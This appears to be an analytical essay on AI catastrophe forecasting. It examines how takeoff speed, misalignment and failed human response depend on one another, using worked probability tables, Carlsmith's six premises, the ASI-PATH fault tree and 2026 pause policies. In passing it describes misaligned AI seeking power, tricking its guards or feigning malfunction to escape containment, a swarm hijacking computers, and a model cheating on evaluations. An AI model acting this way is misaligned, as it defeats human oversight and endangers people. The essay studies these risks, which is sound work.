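Multiplying the two averages gives 0.14, which is higher than P(F,M), so F and M are negatively dependent. P(M|F) is about 0.36, below the average P(M) of 0.4, because most fast takeoffs start late, after more alignment research. But a policy that turned an early start into a late one would raise P(F,M) from 0.10 to 0.15 while lowering P(M). A change that makes one of two negatively dependent premises less likely can therefore make their combination more likely.

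Both halves of this trade-off may be smaller than the table assumes. Extra years help little if researchers have nothing relevant to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

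The overhang from a short delay is also small. At threefold growth a year, six weeks adds about 14% to the stock of computing power. Chip makers would also have less reason to expand during a long halt if they expected it to continue. Research that a delay doesn't restrict might recover a larger share of the lost progress. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

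For a given arrival date of far-superhuman AI, a slower takeoff also starts earlier and has larger effects sooner. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with AGI. If far-superhuman AI arrives in 2035, for example, the upheaval begins in 2034 or 2035 with a six-month takeoff, but in 2029 with a six-year takeoff.

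Those earlier effects could make a failed response (R) more likely in a slow takeoff, raising P(R|M, not F). Governments would face powerful AI sooner, and *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* warns that so much change during takeoff could make earlier work on institutions and policy irrelevant. But if other people own systems that are almost as powerful, a misaligned system will have trouble overpowering them all. That advantage probably matters more, since a response becomes hopeless when one system has a decisive lead. Christiano's point therefore weakens the link between a fast takeoff and a failed response but is unlikely to reverse it.

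### When acceleration provokes a stronger response

People may tolerate gradual change and act only when progress frightens them. Amodei says two developments convinced him in 2026 that AI must slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

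If fast progress and visible misalignment together provoke a much stronger response, P(R|F,M) falls. In worked example 1 it is 0.8 and the joint probability is 0.144. Halving it to 0.4 gives

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072

A failed response is now slightly less likely given F and M than in all other cases (0.4 compared with about 0.43), which reverses one dependence. But misalignment is still more likely in a fast takeoff, and the joint probability stays above the original simple product of 0.06. It would fall below 0.06 only if the response failed in less than a third of fast, misaligned takeoffs. If people see the misalignment in only half of these takeoffs, and the response still fails 80% of the time in the other half, P(R|F,M) is 0.6 and the joint probability is 0.108.

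Alarm has already changed what developers are willing to propose. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Later that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for restrictions are also growing in Washington. Anthropic says its six-week training delay was a precaution not prompted by any incident, so at least one company has slowed down without waiting for a new shock.

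Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait matters more the faster progress becomes. Suppose a new generation takes six months at the present pace and 18 days at ten times that pace, and that no capabilities research happens during the wait:

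| Wait after each generation | Time per generation | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 days | 10 times |
| 14 days | 32 days | 5.7 times |
| 60 days | 78 days | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 108 days | 1.7 times |

A wait of 60 days or more would slow this takeoff to little more than the pace of present progress. This would lower P(F) before any response to a dangerous system was needed. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and because the rule exempts safety research and the company decides what counts as safety research.

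It is doubtful that companies would keep such limits under pressure. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot check the six-week delay because nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date. It does accept that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised.

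Governments could make limits binding on every developer, but they may act too slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A shock can speed up the decision to act, but not the other steps of a response. Frightening progress is therefore most likely to lower P(R|F,M) if it comes early enough for people to prepare. The acceleration of 2026 may be such a warning, since AI is not yet improving at the speed of a fast takeoff. If the first frightening acceleration is the takeoff itself, the alarm may come too late to change the outcome.

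## How published risk models treat the links between premises

Two risk models can give the same probability of catastrophe but differ in how takeoff speed (F), misalignment (M) and a failed response (R) affect one another. These links determine what an intervention would achieve, so they can matter more than a model's final number. Some links are missing from a model's diagram or list of premises and appear only in the text explaining the reasoning behind it.

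### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and which also make plans and understand what power would do for them.

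| Premise | Credence | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | M |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | M and R |
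| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | R |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | |

Each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is an estimate for a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six credences is therefore a correct use of the chain rule and gives about 5%.

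The numbers may still understate the dependence. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he was used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

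### Where takeoff speed enters Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith does not include takeoff speed among his six premises. He thinks serious risk can arise without a fast takeoff, a sudden jump or an intelligence explosion, so he assumes none of them. But he expects a faster takeoff to leave less time to learn from and correct alignment failures, to cause more upheaval, and to turn a short lead into a large advantage. Speed therefore affects premises 4 and 5, and his credences for them are averages over fast and slow takeoffs.

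Very different links can produce the same averages. Suppose that, once premises 1 to 3 are true, 30% of takeoffs are fast. If speed made no difference to the later premises, fast takeoffs would account for 30% of the risk. The table shows another possibility, with invented figures for each speed that still average to Carlsmith's credences.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | All takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
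| Premise 4 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Premise 5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Contribution to total risk | 3.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |

Fast takeoffs now account for 69% of the risk, although the total is the same. The average for premise 5 gives fast takeoffs more than their original 30% weight, because premise 4 is more likely to hold in them. A forecaster who forgot to adjust the weights would get an average of 0.35 instead of 0.40.

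In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%. He gave no new credences for the premises, so it is unclear which of them he had become more worried about. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could have raised the total to 10% alone, by rising to about 78%, since any other premise would have had to exceed 100%. A rise in premise 3 would mean he thought alignment was much harder, while a rise in premise 5 would mean he thought people were much less able to regain control. Raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh of its value would have had the same effect on the total.

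Carlsmith also allows for the link from M to R. Like Bostrom and Hubinger, he says that more capable misaligned systems may give fewer warnings, even in a gradual takeoff, because they can predict which attempts to gain power would fail.

Carlsmith's model also allows for a negative link. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, the damage could provoke bans or international agreements that would otherwise be out of the question. But earlier warnings evidently did not produce an adequate response in that case, and later ones may fail too. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power, whereas decades of warnings about climate change have not solved the problem. His 40% for premise 5 has to cover both effects, which he does not estimate separately.

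### Fault trees and influence diagrams

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) explicitly includes takeoff speed in its model, ASI-PATH, which combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works down to the events that could produce it. At an AND gate, all the events directly below must happen, while at an OR gate one is enough. An influence diagram uses arrows to show which decisions and events affect others.

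In ASI-PATH, an AI that improves itself becomes superintelligent and causes a global catastrophe. Two things have to happen together, each of which has three conditions:

- The system gains a decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligence through self-improvement has to be possible, someone has to build the AI that starts the process, and containment has to fail.
- The system uses its advantage unsafely. People's attempts to make its goals safe have to fail, it must not make them safe itself, and nothing must deter it.

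Barrett and Baum cover takeoff speed under containment, where they distinguish hard takeoffs from soft ones. They define a hard takeoff as one that proceeds rapidly, "with no opportunity for human intervention". This makes part of the link from fast takeoff to failed human response true by definition, so evidence can show how likely a hard takeoff is, but not whether people could intervene in one.

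The paper describes the link from F to M only in its text. Some researchers hope to train an AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, much as parents raise a child, but this requires a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, people have to rely on whatever they built in beforehand. The arrows in the model's diagrams run from interventions to events, and none connects takeoff speed to goal safety. An analyst who assigned probabilities to the tree and multiplied those of the two main branches would miss this dependence.

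The size of the error depends on whether safe goals require good measures both before and during takeoff, or whether either would be enough. Barrett and Baum do not know which is true, so they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that takeoff is hard, and otherwise it is soft. Containment fails 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 40% of the time in a soft one. Safety measures taken before takeoff fail 80% of the time at either speed. Those taken during takeoff always fail if it is hard and fail 40% of the time if it is soft. Given the takeoff speed, the failures are independent, and all the other conditions for catastrophe hold.

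| Measures needed for safe goals | Goals unsafe, soft takeoff | Goals unsafe, hard takeoff | Risk if the analyst multiplies averages | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during takeoff | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Before and during takeoff | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Ignoring the link from F to M understates the risk by about a sixth if either set of measures is enough, but hardly at all if both are necessary, because goals are then usually unsafe even in a soft takeoff. The choice of gate changes the risk far more than the missing link does, so an analyst who carefully estimates the correlation between speed and misalignment could still get the total badly wrong by choosing the wrong gate.

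Unsafe goals and failed containment also sit in separate branches, although unsafe goals probably make containment more likely to fail. Barrett and Baum mention that a system might trick the people guarding it, or pretend to malfunction so that they disable its containment. A system with safe goals would presumably have less reason to do either. The tree has no arrow for this link from M to R.

The diagrams include review boards as a common cause. A board could stop a risky project or require its developers to use containment, so a weak board would make two of the conditions for catastrophe more likely. The takeoff's start date is another common cause. Barrett and Baum cite researchers who expect an earlier takeoff to be slower, and so easier to contain, but an earlier start would also leave people less time to design a safe system.

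Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in ASI-PATH because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The model is therefore more useful for finding possible dependences than for estimating their strength.

### Branching maps and several routes to catastrophe

One factor can affect several later events, which a linear list of premises does not show. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and the relationships between them. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the field's main disagreements. The project's first software version can also take probability estimates.

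On a map of this kind, takeoff speed can affect both alignment and response, so when a forecaster changes her estimate of speed, her estimates of the other two change automatically. But branching models need many more estimates. An event with three yes-or-no influences needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Most of these combinations have never occurred, so experts would have to guess the probabilities.

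In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give no numerical probabilities and reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. They argue that misalignment, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition can each start a different route to catastrophe. A safeguard that blocks one route may leave the others open, and routes can share weaknesses. For example, if many institutions depend on the same AI model, their failures may be correlated.

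Positive dependence raises the probability that several premises all hold, but lowers the probability that at least one of several routes leads to catastrophe. Suppose two routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 19% if they are independent, but 10% if either both do or neither does. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower an estimate just from knowing that the risks are correlated.

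Sienicki and Sienicki represent the effect of speed as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The gap covers part of both F → M and F → R, since the same lag can leave faults uncorrected and delay a response. But the subtraction makes sense only if both quantities use the same units, and no agreed units exist, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. A widening gap also does not prove that control has become inadequate, because people may have started with a large margin. Comparing the length of a correction cycle with the time between generations of AI is a narrower test, but both can be measured in days.

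### Uncertain estimates that move together

Even a forecaster who has included every link will be unsure of her numbers. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end estimates for his six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also repeatedly drew a value for each premise from a range and multiplied the values. This method narrowed the spread a little, but he notes that it misses certain kinds of correlation.

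Drawing each premise's probability separately can miss correlations, because the draws rarely all come out high or all low. Suppose an optimist gives each of six premises a conditional probability of 0.3, a pessimist gives each 0.9, and an analyst thinks the two are equally likely to be right. She could pick one of their answers at random for each premise, or pick one forecaster at random and use all six of that person's answers.

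| How the analyst draws | Average risk | Chance that the risk is below 3% | Chance that the risk is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each premise | 4.7% | 66% | 1.6% |
| One forecaster for all premises | 26.6% | 50% | 50% |

If the analyst draws an answer separately for each premise, the analyst would conclude that the risk is probably small and almost certainly not above 50%. That conclusion is reasonable only if the forecasters' disagreements about different premises are unrelated. If the pessimist gives high answers throughout because she expects a fast takeoff, her answers should be kept together, because mixing them with the optimist's produces scenarios that neither forecaster believes in.

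Averaging the two answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages also gives 4.7%. As in worked example 2, averaging first loses the information that the high answers go together.

An analyst with survey data can check whether answers about different premises are correlated by multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results with products of answers from different respondents. A large difference means they are correlated, but the analyst can't tell why from the difference alone. The respondents may hold different theories about AI, in which case the analyst should keep each person's answers together. Or some may simply be pessimistic about every question, in which case mixing answers from different people is easier to defend.

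In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that divides the problem into layers. He argues that relationships between the layers make disaster more probable than it might first seem to someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another.

A simple calculation shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose disaster requires four safeguards to fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk is 1/16, or about 6%. But suppose all four have the same unknown failure rate, p, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk is then the average of p⁴, which is 1/5, or 20%. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing, but the failure of one is now evidence that the others are weak.

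### Links and evidence

The table compares how Carlsmith and ASI-PATH handle each link, and adds the most direct evidence from 2026.

| Link | Carlsmith | Barrett and Baum | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F → M | Less time to learn from failures; no separate estimate | Explained in the text, with no arrow | Experiments in which AI agents repaired known alignment failures |
| F → R | Affects premises 4 and 5 | Partly true by definition | Dates of detection and response in two incidents at OpenAI |
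| M → R | Deceptive systems give fewer warnings | Systems may trick their way out; no arrow | Cheating that made one model's ability hard to measure |
| Common causes | Competition between developers | Review boards and start date | Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on automated research |
| Negative links | Serious incidents may provoke restrictions | An earlier start may slow takeoff but leaves less time for safe design | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |

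The link from F to R has the strongest support because the Hugging Face incident provides dates for each stage of a response. Forecasters still have to judge how much the response to a real takeover attempt would differ.

The link from F to M is much more a matter of judgement, because the repair experiments covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

The other links also rest largely on judgement. The cheating was not deliberate concealment, and the figures on automation do not show how much it raises the chance of misalignment. The pauses are real examples of a negative link, but none happened during a fast takeoff.

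Surveys could at least show which links forecasters rely on, by asking them for the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 separately for fast and slow takeoffs. If a forecaster gave similar answers for premise 3 in both cases but very different ones for premise 5, for example, that would mean they worry about speed mainly because people would have too little time to respond.
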